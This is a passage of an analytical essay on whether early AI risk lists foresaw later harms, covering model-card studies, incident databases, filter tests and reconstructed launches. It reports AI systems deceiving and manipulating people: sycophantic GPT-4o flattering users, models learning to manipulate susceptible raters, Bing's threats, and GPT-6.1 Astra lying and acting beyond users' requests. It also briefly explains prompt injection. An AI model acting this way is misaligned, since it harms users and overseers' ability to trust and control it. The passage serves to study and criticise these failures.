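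Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, opened to the public nine months later. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health harms to teenagers, according to a CNN report cited in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The settlement doesn't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths, but it shows that the risk had become serious enough for families to sue and for the companies to settle. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues had written that this risk needed further analysis to establish how likely it was, and anyone who launched a companion chatbot in 2022 could have read their warning and done that analysis.

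They reasoned carefully about how language models would aid fraud. Sending a million emails was already cheap, so a model would not help much with that. It would help scammers by personalising each message, imitating the writing of a relative or colleague, and keeping up the conversation until a gullible victim stood out, which scammers still did by hand. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that by January 2025 fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. In one entry, scammers used deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. Scammers did use AI for impersonation, as predicted, but they often faked faces and voices, while the 2021 list covered only text.

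The prediction about cyberattacks was too cautious. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that future coding tools might produce simple working programs with less and less human help, and that criminals might use them to write malware. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Anthropic's model to carry out most of the operation. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states now use AI tools in their operations. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI in a single year, although CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

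Each paper mentioned cheating at school in half a sentence. Bender, Gebru and colleagues referred to services that write term papers, and Weidinger and colleagues referred to exams. Neither paper indicated that schools would be the first to face this harm. Within about five weeks of ChatGPT's release, New York City's schools had blocked it on their networks.

### The 2024 elections

The best-known failed prediction concerned elections. Weidinger and colleagues had been fairly cautious about it. They thought language models might make disinformation cheaper to produce in bulk, but noted that some experts expected human writers to remain cheaper, and that propagandists might have no reason to give up simpler methods. They suggested that the biggest danger was a false impression of what most people think, and gave the example of a US government consultation on internet regulation that was overwhelmed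 by automated comments in 2017.

Later forecasts were bolder. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, which drew on a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It cited new AI tools and the elections in which nearly three billion people were due to vote during that period.

That same month, a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in phone calls discouraging New Hampshire voters from voting in a primary. But the detectable effects over the year were small. Meta said in December that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around the major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by WIRED magazine and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They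 judged that someone could usually have made something similar to the deceptive ones without AI for a modest sum.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had predicted roughly this outcome in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that the internet already offers far more falsehood than anyone reads and that demand limits its influence, so producing more changes little. Alarmed forecasters had assumed that falsehoods that were cheaper to produce would reach more people and change more votes, but neither effect could be taken for granted.

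Meta's figure leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number. Precautions may also have helped limit the number of fakes, since OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the vote. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments, so the forecasters were right about what the technology could do. But a campaign that already employs competent writers only saves some money by using an equally persuasive machine. The forecasts contained no number, such as the share of voters reached or persuaded, so it is impossible to say how far off they were.

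### What the lists left out

Weidinger and colleagues expected to miss some risks and deliberately excluded others: models that handle images or sound, the working conditions of people who label training data, risks tied to particular applications, and abilities that seemed several leaps beyond the models of the time. Several of these soon became important. For example, the list omits sexual images made without consent because it covers only text.

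Bender, Gebru and colleagues left out different things. Bender has since said that their paper should have covered the labour behind training data and the use of creative work, according to AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026). The paper's premise was that a model only stitches words together, so the worry was that people would trust it when it was wrong. This made it hard to see the harm a model can do with correct output, such as when it finds a real flaw in a bank's software.

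Weidinger and colleagues also did not list the risk of AI agents ignoring their instructions. They left such risks to the literature on AI safety, where researchers had discussed systems that pursue a goal in unwanted ways since well before 2021.

Prompt injection is a better candidate for a real surprise. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads the text follows them. None of the 21 risks covers it, and the name dates only from September 2022. But programmers chose that name because the attack resembles one they had known for decades, in which a visitor types commands into a website's form and the site's database runs them. A security engineer shown an early language model might well have predicted prompt injection.

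Neither list describes a chatbot that agrees with a user until a false belief takes over that person's life. Weidinger and colleagues cited earlier work on a related "yea-sayer" effect, in which a chatbot goes along with a user's stereotype. They also wrote that a model might make people more confident in unfounded opinions, but they predicted that the result would be political polarisation. People who later classified incidents had to add categories for such cases. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* started from ten existing categories of harm and added three: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and the sexual exploitation of children.

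Together, the two lists had named most of the main harms, and other researchers had named much of the rest. The failures were usually at level two, in predicting who would suffer and how badly.

### What developers write down

A published warning only helps if the people who build models act on it. Rao and colleagues looked for evidence of whether they do on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share models. Uploaders can add a model card, a description that should cover the model's uses and risks. In July 2024 the site held 461,181 model cards, of which only 64,116, or 14%, had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022.

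Most of those sections had no real content. In 52,983 cases the uploader had left the default prompt for a description of the risks unchanged, and others only referred the reader to another card. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, mentioned risks 37,401 times, but many uploaders had copied their text from an earlier model's card. After removing duplicates and merging similar entries, Rao and colleagues were left with 2,863 distinct risks.

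Many of these hardly reach level one. One card warns that its model "makes mistakes", and another says that its video-generating model "outputs realistic faces". Fraudsters use realistic faces, but the phrase doesn't mention fraud, and a reader could as easily take it for a boast. Other entries are very precise, such as a warning that a model performs poorly on texts longer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). The precise warnings tend to be about the model's performance rather than the people it might affect.

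Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' mentions with two other collections. One was the MIT Risk Repository, which gathers 967 risks from 43 frameworks by researchers and companies. The other was the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents in January 2025. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into seven categories, and its choices matched a human's for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. The shares for five of the categories were:

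| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most mentions in the developers' cards fall into the other two categories. Discrimination and toxic content account for 44% of mentions and 27% of incidents, while technical failures and limitations account for 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. Developers wrote mostly about faults they could find by testing the model on its own, and least about what other people might do with it.

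Rao and colleagues think malicious use gets too little attention because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. That explanation is doubtful for fraud, which Weidinger and colleagues had described in some detail in 2021, and which made up 17% of researchers' entries but only 4% of developers'. It seems more likely that the warnings weren't reaching developers, or that developers didn't think misuse was their responsibility. The claim that developers overlook misinformation is also weak, since their 10% isn't far from the 13% in the incident data.

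### What the shares cannot show

The shares in the table measure how much attention each risk received, so they don't show that researchers predicted malicious use well and social harm badly. Suppose the makers of the study-help chatbot list twenty risks, including bad advice to a distressed pupil, and that risk later causes half of all the serious complaints. The list still predicted the problem, even though it was only 5% of the entries. A researcher who splits inequality into four separate risks also raises its share without foreseeing anything more. Similarly, if a thousand developers copy another developer's warning about bias, the share for bias rises without anyone having thought about it again.

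The comparison also does not separate warnings published before an incident from those published after it. The MIT repository first appeared in 2024, and many of its frameworks are recent, so their authors could have read about incidents before writing their lists. A proper test of foresight would compare an unrevised list from 2021 only with later incidents.

The three collections also cover much more than language models. Early entries in the AI Incident Database include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll. Entry 1697 concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. A chatbot company can learn little about its own foresight from these incidents. Hugging Face is also of limited use for this purpose, because many of its uploaders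 are individuals and it doesn't include the largest companies' internal risk assessments.

Incident databases have their own bias, because most of them rely on news reports. Editors will run a story about a deepfake of a politician, but not about ten thousand people who each got slightly worse pension advice. By its own account, the MIT tracker can't capture harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs, because it rates events individually. The 4% figure for social and economic harm might hardly change even if language models were putting large numbers of translators out of work, so it can't show that the researchers who gave that category 18% were wrong.

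The choice of sources can determine which AI problems appear most common. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a collection of 6,639 classified incidents, of which 6,297 came from databases where programmers report security flaws and only 342 from a database of harms and controversies in the news. Software bugs therefore look like the typical AI problem in this collection.

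Incident totals are no more reliable. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 158 cases of AI systems escaping control in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to the Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (Sina, 2026). In September the commentator Gary Marcus excerpted an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of which weren't known to have caused real-world harm (*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, 2026).

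These organisations counted different things. The increases probably reflect some real growth in harm, but they also reflect more users, more journalists covering the subject and, in the British case, an observatory that had opened only in February. Nobody can convert the totals into rates without knowing how many conversations or tasks each one was drawn from.

### Overreliance after January 2025

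Overreliance and the loss of human agency made up 7% of the researchers' entries but only 2% of incidents, or about 17 cases. Rao and colleagues defended the researchers as forward-looking. The comparison stopped in January 2025, so later events can partly test that defence.

The incident database's numbering has almost doubled since then. If the numbers correspond roughly to entries, overreliance would now need about 120 cases to reach the researchers' figure of 7% of the total, so about one in eight of the newer incidents would have to involve it. The lawsuits over teenagers and the tracker's new category for psychological harm suggest that the share has risen, as the researchers expected, but neither shows that it has reached 7%.

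The answer also depends on how researchers define the categories. An earlier study of the same database, which Rao and colleagues cite, found that a broad category called "human autonomy and integrity" was among the most common. A narrower category, overreliance, accounts for 2%.

Comparing shares of incidents may be the wrong test here, because a death and an embarrassing search result each count as one incident. If overreliance causes few incidents but some of the worst, researchers had good reason to give it more space than its share of incidents would suggest.

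### Would existing filters have stopped known failures?

Companies don't have to predict every failure if a filter around the model will catch it. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether filters would have caught failures that had already happened. They work for Giskard, which sells AI testing, so they have some interest in finding that filters aren't enough. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which a substantial part of the conversation was public. For each, they wrote a corrected version in which the chatbot behaves properly.

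All 68 cases are text conversations, which makes the collection more relevant to language models than the general incident data. The mix of problems is also very different. Misinformation accounts for more than a third of the failures, compared with 13% in the AI Incident Database. In one case, an Air Canada chatbot told a customer about a discount he could not get. Both developers and researchers therefore seem to have given too little weight to misinformation from chatbots. The collection contains little evidence about fraud, because scammers don't publish their conversations and it includes only failures that could hurt the company running the chatbot.

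Le Jeune and colleagues also recorded what happened to the product after each failure. Its operation did not change in 69% of cases, while companies patched it in 19% and shut it down in 12%. Some of the failures in the 69% were trivial, and companies may have repaired others without saying so. Even so, the argument for rapid hindsight assumes that a failure leads to a repair, and there is no sign of one for most of these failures, all of which had become public.

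They then ran the original and corrected conversations through ten moderation systems, which companies use to catch harmful messages. OpenAI's flagged 8 of the 68 failures and Google's Perspective flagged 7, both without false alarms. Microsoft's flagged 33, with one false alarm. LLM Guard, a free collection of detectors, flagged 52 but also 35 of the 68 corrected conversations, and that many false alarms would make a chatbot close to unusable.

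The low scores are unsurprising because developers built most of these filters to catch hate, violence and similar content, and a polite falsehood about an airline's discounts contains none of that. A filter without access to the airline's rules can't detect the error. Many filters also check messages one at a time, so they can miss failures that only become apparent over a whole conversation.

General-purpose language models did much better when Le Jeune and colleagues gave them descriptions of ten types of hazard and asked them to judge whole conversations. GPT-4o flagged 61 of the 68 failures with five false alarms, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 60 with three. But the ten types came from the same incidents, so the descriptions covered problems that people had already found. GPT-4o had also written the first drafts of the corrected conversations, and some failures, such as those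 of Microsoft's Tay, were famous enough that accounts of them may have been in the models' training data.

The result is still partly encouraging, because a model can often recognise a type of failure once somebody has described it clearly. A good description written before launch could therefore be very useful. To measure how useful, researchers would have to finalise the list of hazards and then test it on failures discovered afterwards.

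## Launches reconstructed from company accounts and reporting

Published lists and incident databases reveal little about what a company knew on the day it released a model. A few launches have left a better record, made up of the company's own account, interviews with its staff, and court filings. The same five questions are worth asking about each:

1. Had anyone described the harm publicly beforehand?
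2. Did anyone inside the company raise it?
3. Did the company measure it?
4. Who could have stopped the release?
5. What did the repair cost, and who paid?

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The fullest record is of the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of it within days. In November the New York Times published an investigation by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

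The update combined several changes that engineers hoped would make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

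Each change had looked beneficial on its own. As a hypothetical example of how that can happen, suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter him. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer earns 0.8 − 0.2*w* and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so flattery earns more once *w* exceeds 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.15 and two changes each raise it by 0.15, engineers who test either change alone will find that the honest answer still earns more, because *w* is only 0.3. With both changes, *w* is 0.45, and training begins to favour flattery.

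Engineers built many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those with a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one version, known inside OpenAI as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

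Users' approval of the model was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' approval. Any fault that users enjoyed would pass through both training and testing.

The remaining check was hands-on testing by experienced staff, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI and the Times differ on how clearly the testers warned of the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, that some worried more about a change in tone and style, and that some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Employees whose objections proved right may remember them as clearer than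 they were, and a company explaining an embarrassing mistake has a reason to describe them as vague. In both accounts, experts had doubts about this version before its release, and OpenAI followed the results of the user trial.

Nobody could support those doubts with a measurement, because OpenAI's tests before launch did not include one for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying how models mirror users and how users come to rely on them emotionally, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The Model Behavior team could object to a release but evidently couldn't block it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the company's leaders could have held it back.

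OpenAI released HH on 24 and 25 April, and users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began rolling HH back on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. OpenAI disclosed their doubts in its second account, on 2 May.

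### Whether OpenAI could have predicted it

OpenAI's remark that "We can't predict every issue" is true as a general statement, but sycophancy in GPT-4o is a poor example.

Researchers had been warning publicly about sycophancy for several years. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra described "sycophant" models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. In December 2022 a team at Anthropic led by Ethan Perez published a test that gave a model a short biography hinting at the user's politics, then asked it a question on which liberals and conservatives disagree. The team counted how often the model gave the answer the user would probably like. Larger models did so more often, and training on human preferences did not eliminate the tendency. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from three companies, including OpenAI. They also found, in a set of human ratings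 of the kind developers use in training, that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

The closest match came in November 2024, when Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on simulated thumbs-up ratings and found that the models learned to manipulate users to earn them. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Anyone who knew this result had reason to distrust a favourable average from a user trial.

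OpenAI had already singled out sycophancy from the dozens of unwelcome behaviours that researchers had described. The Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and by the company's own account its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". This earlier attention matters because the right papers are easy to pick out afterwards, and no company can test for all the behaviours they describe before every update.

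OpenAI had reached level two, since it had tied a named harm to a product. It had no estimate of how often the harm would occur, although employees were already working on a test. Deployment simulation would have been suitable because the fault showed up in so many ordinary chats. The company then launched despite its testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its own chronology describes a bad decision about a known risk more than a failure of prediction.

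It would have been harder for OpenAI to foresee how extreme the flattery would be, or how strongly people would react. The company drew some sensible lessons, promising to add a sycophancy test, to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to give weight to testers' judgement even when user trials look good.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI acted quickly on hindsight, starting the rollback four days after the release began, but the version it restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI had released that version, called GG, in late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI released a less flattering default model,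 GPT-5.

HH's fault was obvious from a single silly answer, which people could post online and mock, whereas the trouble with GG and similar versions built up over weeks of private conversation. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

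The Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Those figures don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have become ill anyway. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. That percentage doesn't establish cause either, but it is the kind of estimate that belongs at level three. OpenAI could presumably have made a similar estimate months earlier from conversations it already held.

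In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, some OpenAI staff became worried about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to give people artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the underlying model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about the issue in memos and on Slack, and some thought that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content", which covered only part of what had worried Krueger. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She said this after the event, but the memos were written before it, which makes her claim much stronger than one based on hindsight alone.

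In the autumn of 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. Still, a few months later OpenAI chose the ChatGPT update known as HH partly because it brought people back every day, and the company was still pursuing growth in daily use in October 2025.

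The HH rollback gave OpenAI a busy week and drew some ridicule. Replacing the flattering models altogether also hurt some users, who found GPT-5 colder and felt that they had lost a friend. They had become attached to the older models while the company was working out what was wrong.

### Tay and Bing

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon found that they could make it repeat whatever they typed, and the company took it offline after about 16 hours. On 25 March, Peter Lee, a senior executive in Microsoft's research division, wrote that the team had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. The team had also gained confidence from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that about 40 million people were using in China, where the online environment was very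 different.

Before Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay, outsiders had come close to describing the exact attack later used against it. In February 2015, the website Gawker tricked an automated Coca-Cola account into posting lines from *Mein Kampf*. Hobbyists who ran Twitter bots were already sharing free lists of words for bots to avoid. Microsoft alone decided to launch Tay, and no estimate of how often it would say something vile has become public. Switching Tay off was easy for the company but did nothing for the people it had insulted. One of them, the game developer Zoë Quinn, wrote that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed.

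In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of people access to a Bing search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In long conversations, the chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Unlike Tay, it did this without needing users to supply the words.

In its review of the first week, Microsoft reported that users had given 71% of answers a thumbs-up. It had found that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. It also said that people were using the chatbot for social entertainment, which it "didn't fully envision", even though the company had built Tay for entertainment.

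Warnings also preceded Bing's launch. In November 2022 a user of an early version complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude and belligerent, though it isn't clear whether the complaint reached the product team. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing the launch. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the columnist that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But the columnist had discovered it by talking to the chatbot for about two hours, which a paid tester could also have done. Scott's argument is stronger for faults so rare that finding one takes a very large number of conversations.

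Ten days after the launch, Microsoft applied a simple fix by limiting each conversation to five questions. The limit mostly inconvenienced users who wanted long conversations, and Microsoft soon began to relax it.

The two launches were a repeated failure in that Microsoft tested each chatbot against the uses it expected, and the public then used it in other ways. Other companies could have learned from Bing that long conversations needed separate tests. The episode started a discussion inside OpenAI about how models might manipulate people. But OpenAI did not acknowledge until August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health only three years after Bing's launch.

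### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork, much as a pupil might use the study-help chatbot. Within months he was confiding in it about his mental health. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. HH, the update that OpenAI rolled back, was released two weeks after his death, so it can't have played any part.

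His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, and OpenAI disputes important parts of their complaint. The complaint, as summarised in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to depend on it, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family, and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week in April. If so, OpenAI was measuring the danger to Adam in each message but had not arranged for anyone to act on the measurements.

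They also allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts, which they infer from a document the company later published about GPT-5. Such tests can miss failures in long conversations. If a safeguard works 99% of the time for each risky message, and each message is independent of the others, the chance that it works for all of 300 such messages is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test of single prompts would still show a 99% success rate. If the safeguard also weakens as the conversation goes on, as OpenAI says its safeguards can, the chance of it working every time is below 5%.

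The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports the family's claim that Altman brought forward the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". According to the complaint, he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

OpenAI said in its answer, filed that November, that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Claims Journal (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The two sides could both be right about the transcripts, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still say terrible things in between.

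TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, and pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. Defence lawyers often list every argument available, so the word "unforeseeable" may not be significant here. It is hard to accept as a description of what the company expected, because OpenAI had forbidden this use and was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide. It had less warning of how well its safeguards would work with one teenager over several months.

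Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the family's complaint that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. Cutting off a distressed person mid-conversation could also do harm, so a company would have had to ask clinicians and run tests to get this right, preferably before the launch. On the day the family sued, OpenAI admitted to cases "where content that should have been blocked wasn't", according to Gizmodo, and announced plans for parental controls and easier access to emergency services.

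The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping, and Adam's father had opposed it. By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected at least 50, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

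Florida sued OpenAI in June, and more suits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight October suits by state attorneys general, who accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. They also count four by individuals, whose lawyers expect to join the San Francisco group. None of these steps decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

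A trial may never settle the question either. A Florida court dismissed the best-known suit against Character.AI after the company settled in January, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement because early filings often omit circumstances. That is a fair request when the question is what caused a death. But the disputed transcripts matter much less to whether the company had considered the risk beforehand, and the evidence from 2020 on that point is already damaging.

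### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. People had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). An assistant that works alone can do more damage by overstepping its instructions, because nobody is watching each step.

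The answers to the five questions are almost the reverse of those for HH. The public warning existed in both cases, since researchers had been writing about deceptive AI for years. But here the company had tests for the behaviour, the results counted against the launch, and somebody with the power to stop the release did so. OpenAI itself bore the wasted work and delay of the repair, and the public never used the model.

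The decision also suggests that OpenAI learned from 2025. When it wrote its account of HH, it used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block launches. It promised to change that, and sixteen months later deception was one of the reasons it blocked a launch. A supporter of iterative deployment can fairly call this a success, since a public failure led to a stricter check.

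Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier decision than the one about HH. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so its customers already had a strong new model. Deception and disobedience also make a product worse for paying customers. Users had liked HH and came back to it more often, so stopping it would have meant giving up what looked like commercial success. The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that fails a test and annoys its customers, but there is less reason to think it would hold back one that harms some users while pleasing most of them.

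### Missing cases

Reporters and lawyers reconstruct launches that went wrong, such as the release of image editing in xAI's chatbot Grok, and seldom those that went well. This makes internal warnings look more reliable than they may be. Suppose a company releases 60 updates and its testers object to 20 of them. Only two updates turn out badly, both among those 20. Anyone who investigates the two failures will find that the testers objected to both. But the testers also objected to 18 updates that did not turn out badly, and a manager who had heard those 18 false alarms might reasonably have discounted the next warning.

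Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how accurate this is. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its account of the testers' doubts covers only one of them. Launching HH was a more forgivable mistake if testers often said that a model felt slightly off than if they rarely did.

The public sometimes hears about worries that prove wrong. OpenAI and MIT began a study because ChatGPT's new, more humanlike voice seemed likely to make people attached to the chatbot. External testers had told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. The researchers were surprised to find that the voice made no difference. People heard about this result because the same study had a more newsworthy finding about heavy use.

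The opposite gap is at least as serious. GG was on the market for a month before OpenAI went back to it, and caused no outcry like the one over HH. Without the lawsuits and the Times investigation, outsiders might have counted it as a successful launch. Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will learn how much harm it would have done.

A dated log of every objection testers raise, including those the company overruled without ill effect, would do much to show how good the testers' judgement is. The log would take little effort to keep, but outsiders would need to see all of it, because a company that chose which entries to publish would reintroduce the same selection bias.

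## Interviews and documents on what companies reward

No company has published a full log of its testers' objections, so the best evidence about how companies treat objections comes from the people who raise them. Two research teams interviewed such people at technology companies around the time of ChatGPT's release. A third team interviewed university researchers, who face some of the same choices but have no product to sell.

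*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of "responsible AI" teams, whose job is to find and reduce harms in their companies' products. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on 26 interviews with people doing similar work in the United States. Those interviews took place between February and July 2023 and covered eight companies, five that sell software to businesses and three in social media. Ethics staff in the first study mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but lacked time, money and authority.

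For the university study, *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American institutions. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 could recall unintended consequences from one of their own projects. None looked for them as a routine part of research, and four said they spent no time on it.

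So the profit motive can't be the whole explanation. The academics blamed the pressure to publish quickly, and Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" fits a scientist facing a conference deadline as well as a manager preparing a launch. The academics also said they had no method for anticipating harm. Several relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems, although under US rules those boards are meant to protect the people who take part in a study and not to consider its later effects on society.

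### Who agreed to talk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused, citing non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Ahlawat and colleagues found participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts and referrals. It is unclear which way this skews the results, because frustrated people may be keener to talk, but those who saw the worst decisions may have signed the strictest agreements.

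Anonymity made frank answers possible, but it also means that nobody can check an account against the record of a particular launch. The field is small, and both teams recruited partly through LinkedIn and referrals, so some people may have taken part in both studies. Interviews are good evidence that something happens and of how it happens, but they don't show how often it happens. Accounts may also depend on who is interviewed, since a manager who overruled an ethics team might describe the decision as a sensible compromise.

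Ali and colleagues also heard from a few people outside the ethics teams. A director at a large technology company told them that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical issues "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in his part of the company. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six replies are very weak evidence, but they fit the ethics staff's complaints.

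### Launch dates and usage figures

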